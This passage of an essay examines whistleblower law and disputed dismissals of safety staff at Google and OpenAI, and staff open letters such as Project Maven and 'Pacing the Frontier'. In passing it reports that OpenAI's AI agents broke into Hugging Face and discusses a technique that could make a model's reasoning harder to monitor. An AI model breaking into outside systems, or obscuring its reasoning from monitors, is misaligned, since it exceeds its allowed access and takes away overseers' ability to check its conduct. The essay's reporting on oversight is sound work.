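Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report violations of the Act, from 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. An employer that punishes someone after a report must prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects people who go public when earlier reports have brought no appropriate action, or when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

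The European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reports about AI in November 2025, several months before the legal protection began.

The directive protects people who report violations, but not those who report dangers as such. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may be a violation. The larger problem is that much of the work on frontier models takes place in California, where an engineer probably couldn't use European law to keep her job.

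### Has anyone used these laws?

Little public evidence exists yet. SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to produce an annual, anonymised summary of employees' reports, starting in January 2027. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The summary will cover only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so it won't show how often employees use their companies' internal channels.

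As with the hospital errors Edmondson studied, a low number of reports wouldn't prove that there were few problems. It could also mean that few employees qualify for the protection or that employees don't trust it. The law doesn't require the Attorney General to publish how many reports led a company to change something.

AI workers have also tried using older laws. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. The regulator has a rule against such agreements, and Gitau and colleagues recommend a similar rule for AI. So even where the law doesn't protect employees who warn about a dangerous model, it may forbid contracts that stop them from talking to a regulator.

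### Protecting a warning and acting on it

Whistleblower law is most useful for the second of the four steps, voicing a problem. It can cancel a contract that forbids criticism, penalise retaliation and give a frightened employee somewhere to report the problem. Such protection would have helped Kokotajlo, who stood to lose a specific sum under a specific agreement. It is less helpful against milder pressures, such as a reputation for negativity, because courts cannot control how colleagues feel about someone.

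SB 53 helps with the third step by requiring companies to share reports with their directors every quarter. A manager at a large AI company can't lawfully keep an anonymous report from the board indefinitely, the way a manager at Marshall could keep the Challenger engineers' objection from his superiors. But quarterly reporting may be far too slow, since OpenAI began withdrawing its GPT-4o update within a week of releasing it.

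The fourth step, acting on the warning, is still almost entirely up to the company. A court can decide whether an executive fired someone for raising a concern, but would struggle to decide whether the executive gave the concern enough weight. California's Attorney General can pass reports on to other authorities and seek penalties for broken transparency rules, but SB 53 doesn't include a power to stop a release. The European Commission can go further under the AI Act and order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

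## Disputed dismissals at Google and OpenAI

Where the law forbids a company to fire an employee for warning about a danger, the company can still fire them for breaking its rules. Since 2020, Google and OpenAI have parted with several people who had criticised a decision or pressed for more attention to safety. Each time, the company gave some other reason for the departure, and the person who left disputed it.

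### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper warning that very large language models were costly to train, picked up prejudices from their training text and could lead people to think the models understood language. Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it.

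Gebru set conditions, including that Google tell her who had criticised the paper, and wrote that if Google couldn't meet them she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed a group of women colleagues and their allies, telling them to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents changed nothing. In early December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of her email to the group were not what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her.

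Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper overlooked relevant work and that its authors had sent it for internal review a day before the deadline, although the rules required two weeks' notice. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, answered that reviewers had only ever checked his own papers for sensitive material, never for how well they covered the literature. One researcher's experience doesn't show how Google treated everyone else. But if Google usually let late papers through, Gebru may have broken the rule and still lost her job for another reason.

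The main emails about Gebru's departure soon became public, so outsiders know more about it than about any of the later departures. They still disagree about whether her conditional offer to leave counts as a resignation.

Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021 the company locked Mitchell's account, and the next month it fired her, saying she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data outside the company. According to press reports, she had used a program to search her messages for examples of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to speak up about race and gender inequity. The two sides may have been describing the same files, because proving mistreatment requires evidence that is confidential at most companies.

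Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to look into how Gebru's departure came about. Google finished its review in February 2021 and changed some procedures, but it didn't publish its findings, so the review couldn't settle the dispute for people outside the company.

### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, relied on an unnamed person with knowledge of the situation and couldn't establish what the two had supposedly leaked. OpenAI gave no explanation. The Decoder, in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, guessed that the leak might have concerned Q*, a secret project on reasoning, partly because the Q* leak was the only major one at OpenAI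 in recent memory.

Aschenbrenner gave his own account in a podcast interview that June, which Transformer summarises in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or algorithms. He showed it to colleagues and a couple of leaders, most of whom found it helpful. A few weeks later, OpenAI suffered a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed the company's leaders about security, and HR gave him a formal warning.

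The alleged leak came later and involved notes Aschenbrenner had written on safety and security measures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. According to NDTV, he had sent them to three outside researchers for feedback. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing drafts like this was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". He also said the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, although it had already published a similar timetable.

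Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him he was getting "a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo. If so, OpenAI fired him over the notes, instead of warning him, because he had gone to the board. He also said that a company lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI, and what he had done when the board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who hadn't signed a letter calling for Altman's return.

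OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised had not led to his departure. He and the company disagree about what it told him when it fired him, and their accounts are the only public evidence. Even less is public about Izmailov, who hadn't publicly raised an objection before OpenAI fired him.

### The executive who opposed adult mode

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content for adults in ChatGPT. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, The Wall Street Journal reported. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI reportedly told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, according to Landymore in Futurism.

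TechSpot reports that an OpenAI advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked the company to reconsider the plan. That makes Beiermeister's objection look reasonable, but it isn't evidence of whether she discriminated against a colleague. If she did, OpenAI had to act regardless of her views on adult mode.

OpenAI had a better excuse for saying little in this case than in the others, because the details would also expose the man she had allegedly mistreated. The public knows the accusation and the denial, but not what evidence OpenAI had, who assessed it or how the company had handled similar complaints.

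### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and tested whether models were misaligned, or pursued goals their developers didn't intend. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety can catch up.

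A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. It focused more on what their former colleagues would now be afraid to do than on getting their jobs back. Until that month, they wrote, staff could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and the company encouraged them to draw on independent safety organisations. They said they had followed the working norms of the time. If conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, nobody at OpenAI could know what was allowed.

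Earlier employees had described OpenAI as less open. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. But he was talking about publication, while Korbak and colleagues were mostly defending internal debate and work with outside partners. OpenAI may also have become more open after 2024.

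The three researchers had a reason to describe the old norms as permissive, because their defence depends on it. They had also done well under those norms, and people who find it easy to disagree may not notice when colleagues find it hard. But having just lost their jobs, they had little other reason to praise OpenAI's culture.

Unlike Gebru and Beiermeister, they didn't name a particular decision that OpenAI had punished them for opposing. Balesni wrote on X that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. That is a claim about what they worked on and whom they worked with, which is harder to test than a claim that someone was fired days after raising an objection.

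### What each of them said had happened

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. By his account, he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done or when, and he got nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). In the letter, he and his colleagues said that OpenAI had never run an investigation like this one, that it was writing its policies as the work went on, and that he had made every effort to follow them.

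Balesni's explanation concerned a second project, in which he was working with several companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that developers could still check it for misbehaviour. This required talking to people outside OpenAI. He said he had coordinated with board members and top executives, checked with his own managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He wrote on X that in his last call with OpenAI he was told he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

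Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, not outside organisations. The executive had given her access so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared unlabelled in the same inbox as her own. She accidentally opened a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to cut off her access.

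They also responded to rumours. On 1 September The Information had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. The three said they weren't the source and that the article had hurt their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard rumours that someone had shared a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them. They also denied telling the press about their dismissals.

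### What OpenAI said

OpenAI's explanation changed little as the company added details. On 1 October it said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, the day after the letter came out, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covers the second statement, in which the company also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust".

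OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, each of the three had broken its policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. If that is right, neither Wang's single accidental click nor Korbak's messages to METR can fully explain the dismissals. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the other violations were.

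OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo that it had sent to staff the day before the letter became public. In the memo, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's three recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The first recommendation was that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or narrow what evaluators could see. But the evaluators OpenAI named in November included METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to start. Their worst fear hasn't happened, though the evaluators' access is limited.

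The second recommendation would require a greater sacrifice from OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues want frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor for as long as they rely on monitoring for safety. If OpenAI strongly agrees, it should be willing to give up a more capable design when nobody can follow how the model reasons. Outsiders can judge this only if the company reports how easy each new model is to monitor.

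The third was to reaffirm publicly that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set out how they may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI has publicly agreed with the first part, which helps, but guidance on working with external organisations matters more to an employee wondering whether she can answer an evaluator's email.

### Why outsiders can seldom tell

The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI says the rules were clear, while the researchers say staff were still working them out during the Hugging Face investigation. Both could be partly right if OpenAI had a clear general policy on sensitive information but hadn't decided how it applied to investigators who were supposed to see such information. Records could settle much of the dispute.

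| Disputed point | Records that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether Korbak told METR more than he should have | His messages, and the written rules on the day he sent each one |
| Whether Balesni's managers had approved what he shared | His exchanges with them, and the documents before and after he edited them |
| Whether Wang opened the email by accident | Her requests to the IT department, the access logs and her message to the executive |
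| Whether OpenAI treated the three as it treats others | Earlier breaches of the same policies, and what happened to the people responsible |

OpenAI holds almost all of these. METR should have its side of the correspondence with Korbak, but it declined to comment on the dismissals. METR needs OpenAI's cooperation to do its work, so its silence isn't evidence for either side.

Companies usually keep personnel matters private, partly to protect themselves, but also because colleagues who give evidence may expect confidentiality and a detailed public accusation could ruin someone's career. A dismissed employee can therefore tell a full and sympathetic story while the company offers a sentence or two. The company's vagueness does not imply guilt, because a company with a good case would probably be just as vague.

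A real violation doesn't rule out retaliation either. Safety researchers handle secrets every day, and much of their work involves outsiders. Suppose a researcher has a 1% chance each week of sharing something that breaks a strict reading of the rules. Over a year, her chance of doing so at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. A company that wanted to get rid of her could search her messages and have a good chance of finding a genuine breach. The useful test for retaliation is whether the company would have searched her messages, and fired her over what it found, if she had been less troublesome.

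The timing of a dismissal is also weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Suppose a company dismisses 2% of its staff every year for good reasons, and 200 employees have raised serious concerns. It will dismiss about four of them in a typical year even if it never retaliates, and each dismissal will look suspicious. If it dismissed 12, retaliation would be more likely. But people who raise safety concerns may also handle more secrets, and so have more chances to break the rules. A fair comparison would need the dismissal rate among people in similar jobs who had not raised concerns, which no AI company publishes.

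Unwritten rules make the problem worse. Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Balesni in 2026 gave similar defences. Each claimed to have removed the sensitive parts of a document and shared it as people at OpenAI normally did. Either OpenAI failed to make its rule clear in the two years between the cases, or it had a clear rule that some of its safety staff routinely ignored. OpenAI could show which is true by publishing the policy that applied in September 2026, without revealing anything about the individuals.

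These cases don't prove that either company retaliated against anyone. Aschenbrenner's account resembles the later ones, which is a reason to investigate OpenAI's practices, but the resemblance could be because people who break information rules tend to make similar excuses. Gebru's case has the clearest link between a criticism and a departure, because Google cited the email in which she had complained.

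### Colleagues don't need proof

Remaining employees have to decide whether to speak up before they know who was right about a disputed dismissal. Suppose an engineer thinks an objection has a 5% chance of stopping a bad launch, which she values at 100, so objecting is worth 5 to her. If she values keeping her job at 200, she will object only if she thinks the chance of losing it is below 2.5%.

Suppose she also thinks that an honest company would fire an objector 0.5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, and a vindictive one 10% of the time. If she sees a 10% chance that her company is vindictive, she puts her risk at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or about 1.5%, and speaks up. After three colleagues lose their jobs, she may raise that chance to 50%, which puts her risk at about 5.3%, and she keeps quiet. She would keep quiet at any chance above about 21%, so she can believe that OpenAI is probably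 telling the truth and still say nothing.

This calculation depends on what she believes about the company's motives, not on the motives themselves. A fair dismissal that looks unfair can therefore do as much damage as an unfair one. The statement "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" will reassure her only if it makes her fairly confident that it is true, and a company that did retaliate would say the same thing.

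The best evidence that such fears last comes from Google, where many of the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' 2023 study cited Gebru's departure as a warning. The evidence from OpenAI in 2026 is mainly the accounts of people it dismissed. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups, "you could be next, without being told why". She may be right, but she was outside the company when she wrote this, and no survey shows whether staff became quieter after 1 October.

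Public accusations may add to the fear, since staff who might have believed OpenAI's account now have a reason to doubt it. The three may still have been right to speak out, because rumours were already circulating inside the company and people tend to guess when they lack information, as The Decoder did with Q* in 2024.

### The case for keeping secrets

Companies have good reasons to punish people who mishandle information. A leaked training method, for instance, could help a reckless rival catch up. Aschenbrenner himself complained that OpenAI guarded its secrets too poorly.

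Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, replied to the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. He wrote that safety staff at AI companies had long been free to voice worries about catastrophe in public, and that company leaders had even supported this, as long as nobody broke trust by sharing secrets. He warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to meetings if those staff reserved the right to expose what they heard.

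That is a strong argument, and it applies to the first step as much as the second. A safety researcher who isn't invited to meetings won't notice problems she might have reported. If product engineers expect their candid messages to end up in a newspaper, they'll also write fewer of them, and everyone will debate less openly. OpenAI needs trust to work with outsiders too, since it can hardly give METR thousands of internal messages if it can't rely on the people handling them.

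The argument is weaker for contact that the company has asked for. OpenAI had invited METR in, and an investigation isn't worth much if staff are afraid to answer questions. Korbak had already seen the messages, so the need to protect secrets doesn't explain why OpenAI would refuse to tell him privately which ones had broken which rule.

### What would make the next dismissal easier to judge

The easiest remedy is a written rule on outside contact. It could list the organisations staff may talk to and the kinds of information that always need approval, and specify who gives approval and how quickly they must answer. It should also protect anyone who acts on an approval, even if a more senior person later decides it was a mistake. Under such a rule, Balesni's case would depend on whether he had an approval on file.

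Written rules can also be too restrictive. Under OpenAI's terms for Apollo's embedded team, an employee who isn't on the approved list knows exactly what is allowed, as Korbak and colleagues asked, but she has lost the informal contact they were trying to protect.

Written reasons would help almost as much. A company could give each person it dismisses for misconduct a letter naming the rule, the dates and the evidence, and let her publish it with any trade secrets removed. This deals with most of the privacy problem, because the employee chooses whether to make the letter public. If she complained in public but refused to show the letter, colleagues could draw their own conclusions. Lawyers often advise companies against putting reasons in writing, since the letter could become evidence in court. A company confident in its reasons should accept that risk rather than leave its safety team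 frightened.

Wang's and Beiermeister's cases would need something more, because they depend on disputed facts and other people's private information. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence without publishing it and determine whether the violation happened, how the company had treated others who did the same thing, and whether anyone involved in the decision had discussed the employee's objections. The last question matters most in Aschenbrenner's case, and a reviewer might be able to answer it in an afternoon by reading notes from the meetings.

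If the employee has recently raised a safety concern, the reviewer should look at the case before the dismissal takes effect, since colleagues will form an opinion within hours of hearing the news. If the employee really is leaking secrets, the company can cut off their access straight away while the review goes on. The company shouldn't choose the reviewer alone, and it should commit in advance to publishing the answers. Google promised an inquiry into Gebru's departure and carried it out, but staff couldn't read the review, so they learned little about whether they could safely criticise the company.

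## Staff letters at Google and the frontier AI companies

It is harder for a company to fire 4,000 critics than three. Since 2018, staff at Google, OpenAI and other AI companies have signed several mass letters. The people in charge soon gave way in two cases, though in one of them the staff were demanding the return of their chief executive.

### Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Defense Department use AI to identify objects in drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Google had assured staff that the software wouldn't fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories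 answered that the military could easily use it to help with both once it was delivered.

The letter's signatures grew to about 4,000, less than 5% of the staff of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and about a dozen people resigned. In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that Google wouldn't renew the contract when it ended in 2019. People who heard her said she described the backlash as terrible for the company. The backlash included press coverage and protests by academics, but Google's own staff had done much to start it. The evidence that this letter changed a company's decision is more direct than the evidence for any other letter.

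The request was also cheap to grant. Greene put the contract at $9 million, although leaked emails showed that executives hoped it might grow to $250 million a year. Assuming it costs $300,000 to replace an engineer, a dozen resignations would cost Google $3.6 million, but losing one signatory in 20, or 200 people, would cost $60 million, more than six times Greene's figure. Executives might have accepted that loss if they were sure of getting $250 million a year.

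Some engineers could refuse work as well as sign letters. Nine of them refused to build a security feature that Google needed to bid for more sensitive military work, and Google postponed the feature.

A few days after Greene's announcement, Pichai published a set of AI principles. He promised that Google wouldn't build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms, but said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. This was less than the signatories had asked for, and in February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Two of its leaders, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security.

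Staff had already lost much of their influence by then. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its employees, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. Three months later, several said they had received no meaningful response. Google had fired about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. About the same share of staff had objected in 2018, but Google now wanted defence work more, and large layoffs in 2023 had given employees less reason to think the company needed them.

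### The letter to bring back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. The next morning, an internal memo to staff attributed his removal to a "breakdown in communication" and not "malfeasance", The Information reported. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest, and Microsoft offered to hire both men and anyone who followed them.

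By Monday morning 505 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the board. They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. About 738 employees, or 96% of the staff, eventually signed. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped to remove Altman and later apologised, according to Gizmodo. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

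Surprisingly, 96% of OpenAI's staff agreed about a dispute when hardly any of them knew the facts. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues report in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* that staff had been arguing about safety before the board acted. Someone could believe that OpenAI was moving too fast and still want Altman back, but one might expect more than 4% to hesitate.

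Some employees described pressure to sign. One told Business Insider that long-serving colleagues with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and phoned others late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said in 2024 that staff believed the company would collapse without him and that many feared retaliation if he returned and they hadn't supported him. Toner had her own decision to defend, but a visible list does put pressure on people whose names are missing, especially when few are left. The number of employees who hadn't signed fell from 265, when 505 had signed, to about 32 by the end.

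The number of signatures can't show how many people agreed with the letter. Suppose 60% of employees want Altman back and sign at once, and 90% of the rest sign after seeing that most of their colleagues have. Then 96% will have signed (0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4), although only 60% would have supported his return in a secret ballot. The list would look the same if 96% had wanted him back from the start.

There is a good case that most of the OpenAI employees who signed the letter sincerely wanted what it demanded. The first 505 signed within hours, before the letter was close to unanimous. The board hadn't explained itself, so an employee could reasonably think it had acted recklessly whatever Altman had done. The crisis also threatened a deal in which staff were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Protecting that money was a selfish reason to sign, but employees who signed for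 that reason still wanted the outcome they demanded. In March 2024 a law firm hired by the new board concluded that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal, although OpenAI published only a summary.

Probably a clear majority wanted Altman back and some of the rest went along. Either way, the dissent was unusual because the staff were siding with their chief executive against the directors whose job was to overrule him. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the removal of three directors focused on safety "sort of sealed the deal" for him. He felt that Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since then. The few who hadn't signed the letter, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, remained easy to identify.

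### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They added that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

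The signatories asked for a way to slow down later but did not say that anyone should slow down now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praised this wording because people could sign without agreeing about how bad the risks were or when to act. He also quoted a critic, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the signatories were understating the danger. Soares wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge was safe as they do about whether AI will destroy civilisation, someone would close it immediately. The vagueness probably attracted more signatures, but it also let executives endorse the statement without committing their companies to anything.

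Many of the signatories were senior. The counts below are from the evening of the first day, and Mowshowitz took them from a tally by Andrew Trask. Staff numbers are estimates based on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share | Senior signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
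| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment; Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer |

OpenAI colleagues later put the number of signatories at the company at 394, which would be about 3.8% of staff. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was missing. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. The share of researchers who signed may have been considerably higher than the share of staff, since the staff numbers include salespeople and lawyers.

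Unlike in 2023, employees didn't stand out by refusing to sign. About 96% of OpenAI's employees didn't sign, so those who did probably meant it. But they weren't defying their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day. They may have been more worried about hostile strangers or future employers than about their current managers.

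John Schulman, chief scientist of another AI company, Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A researcher who worries about the pace of AI may assume that her silent colleagues don't. Janis called this the illusion of unanimity. A long public list of signatories corrects that mistake even if no government responds.

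### Did the letter lead to OpenAI's pause?

Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down on its own. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models the company planned to release. OpenAI also kept many tests and training runs for Astra, an upcoming model, on hold until they met stricter security rules. It now required closer monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

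The Deep View, a newsletter, credited OpenAI with listening to the people who had signed the letter, but it inferred this from the order of events. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and didn't mention staff or the letter. Within two days of the letter's publication, Altman was already describing a training pause forced by the break-in. The letter could have started the slowdown only if OpenAI responded almost overnight.

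Anthropic's staff had signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, and its chief executive had joined them, so if signatures led to pauses, Anthropic should have paused first. Instead, it said in mid-August that it wouldn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported a pause at Anthropic in early September, after trouble in a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute. Both companies stopped training after incidents involving their own models, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than the letter.

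Staff may have influenced OpenAI less publicly, through the risk that more of them would leave. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Executives may plausibly have considered this, but Freedman is an outsider and nobody at OpenAI has confirmed it.

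### The limits Altman and Brockman proposed

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that didn't.

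They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of four. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had proposed this a week earlier.

Constantin lists the July letter among the calls that came before the proposal, and the two are similar. The signatories had written that a company would lose too much by slowing down alone, and OpenAI now argued that cautious companies needed shared rules to avoid falling behind. It cited a further pause of its own in September, which it said had come "at a real competitive cost".

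Pachocki is the clearest link, since he signed the letter and later suggested perplexity as the shared measure. But he is also one of the most powerful people at OpenAI, so his role is better evidence that one executive persuaded others than that executives gave in to their staff.

The signatories had addressed their request to the US government, but a Treasury official said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

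### Researchers pressing management

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that researchers influenced OpenAI in other ways. Employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI had recently backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Brockman had also cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

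OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson welcomed the debate inside the company but said that its policy positions ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology". People close to the companies also told Curi that executives were adapting to public hostility and trying to shape rules they now thought inevitable. Both sides have a reason to favour their own account, because employees like to think their arguments mattered and a company doesn't want to appear to give in to staff pressure.

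Brockman's donation is the most promising case, since researchers had objected to that group specifically and he then did what they wanted. But Curi doesn't report that Brockman gave their criticism as his reason. A source close to the Trump administration was surer of the researchers' power, complaining that they had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

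By late November, some employees were objecting to the models themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt that their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

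OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Both companies described steps they had already taken, but neither said that staff objections had led to them. Two dozen sources can't show how widespread the fear is among some 16,000 employees.

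One compromise under discussion was to keep the best models for use inside the companies. Employees who campaign only against a release might accept this as a victory. But as Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and it was mainly an unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face.

### What gave the letters force

| Letter | Share who signed | Threat to leave or refuse work | Position of leaders | Result |
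|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Under 5% of Alphabet | About a dozen resigned, and nine refused related work | Defended the contract at first | Google let the contract end |
| Altman's return, 2023 | About 96% of OpenAI | Nearly everyone threatened to leave | Executives mostly in favour, board against | The board gave way |
| Military contracts, 2024 | About 5% of DeepMind | No mass threat | Unmoved | No meaningful response |
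| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 3.3% of OpenAI, 9.8% of Anthropic | None | In favour | The two companies endorsed it |

The share of staff who sign a letter explains little on its own about whether it succeeds. About 5% were enough in 2018, when Google had other customers and only a small contract to lose, but a similar share failed in 2024. In 2023, OpenAI's board had to take the threat by 96% of staff to leave seriously, because the company would hardly have existed without them and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

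Publicity helped in 2018, when Google was trying to protect its reputation with customers and recruits. The press also covered the DeepMind letter, to no obvious effect. Bad publicity seems to work when a company cares more about its image than about what its critics want it to give up.

When leaders agree with a letter, the signatories are more likely to get what they want, but it is harder to tell whether the letter made any difference. Amodei would probably have wanted tools to slow AI down even if no one else at Anthropic had signed. The letter may still have helped executives who already agreed, by showing a rival or a reluctant colleague that the idea had wide support.

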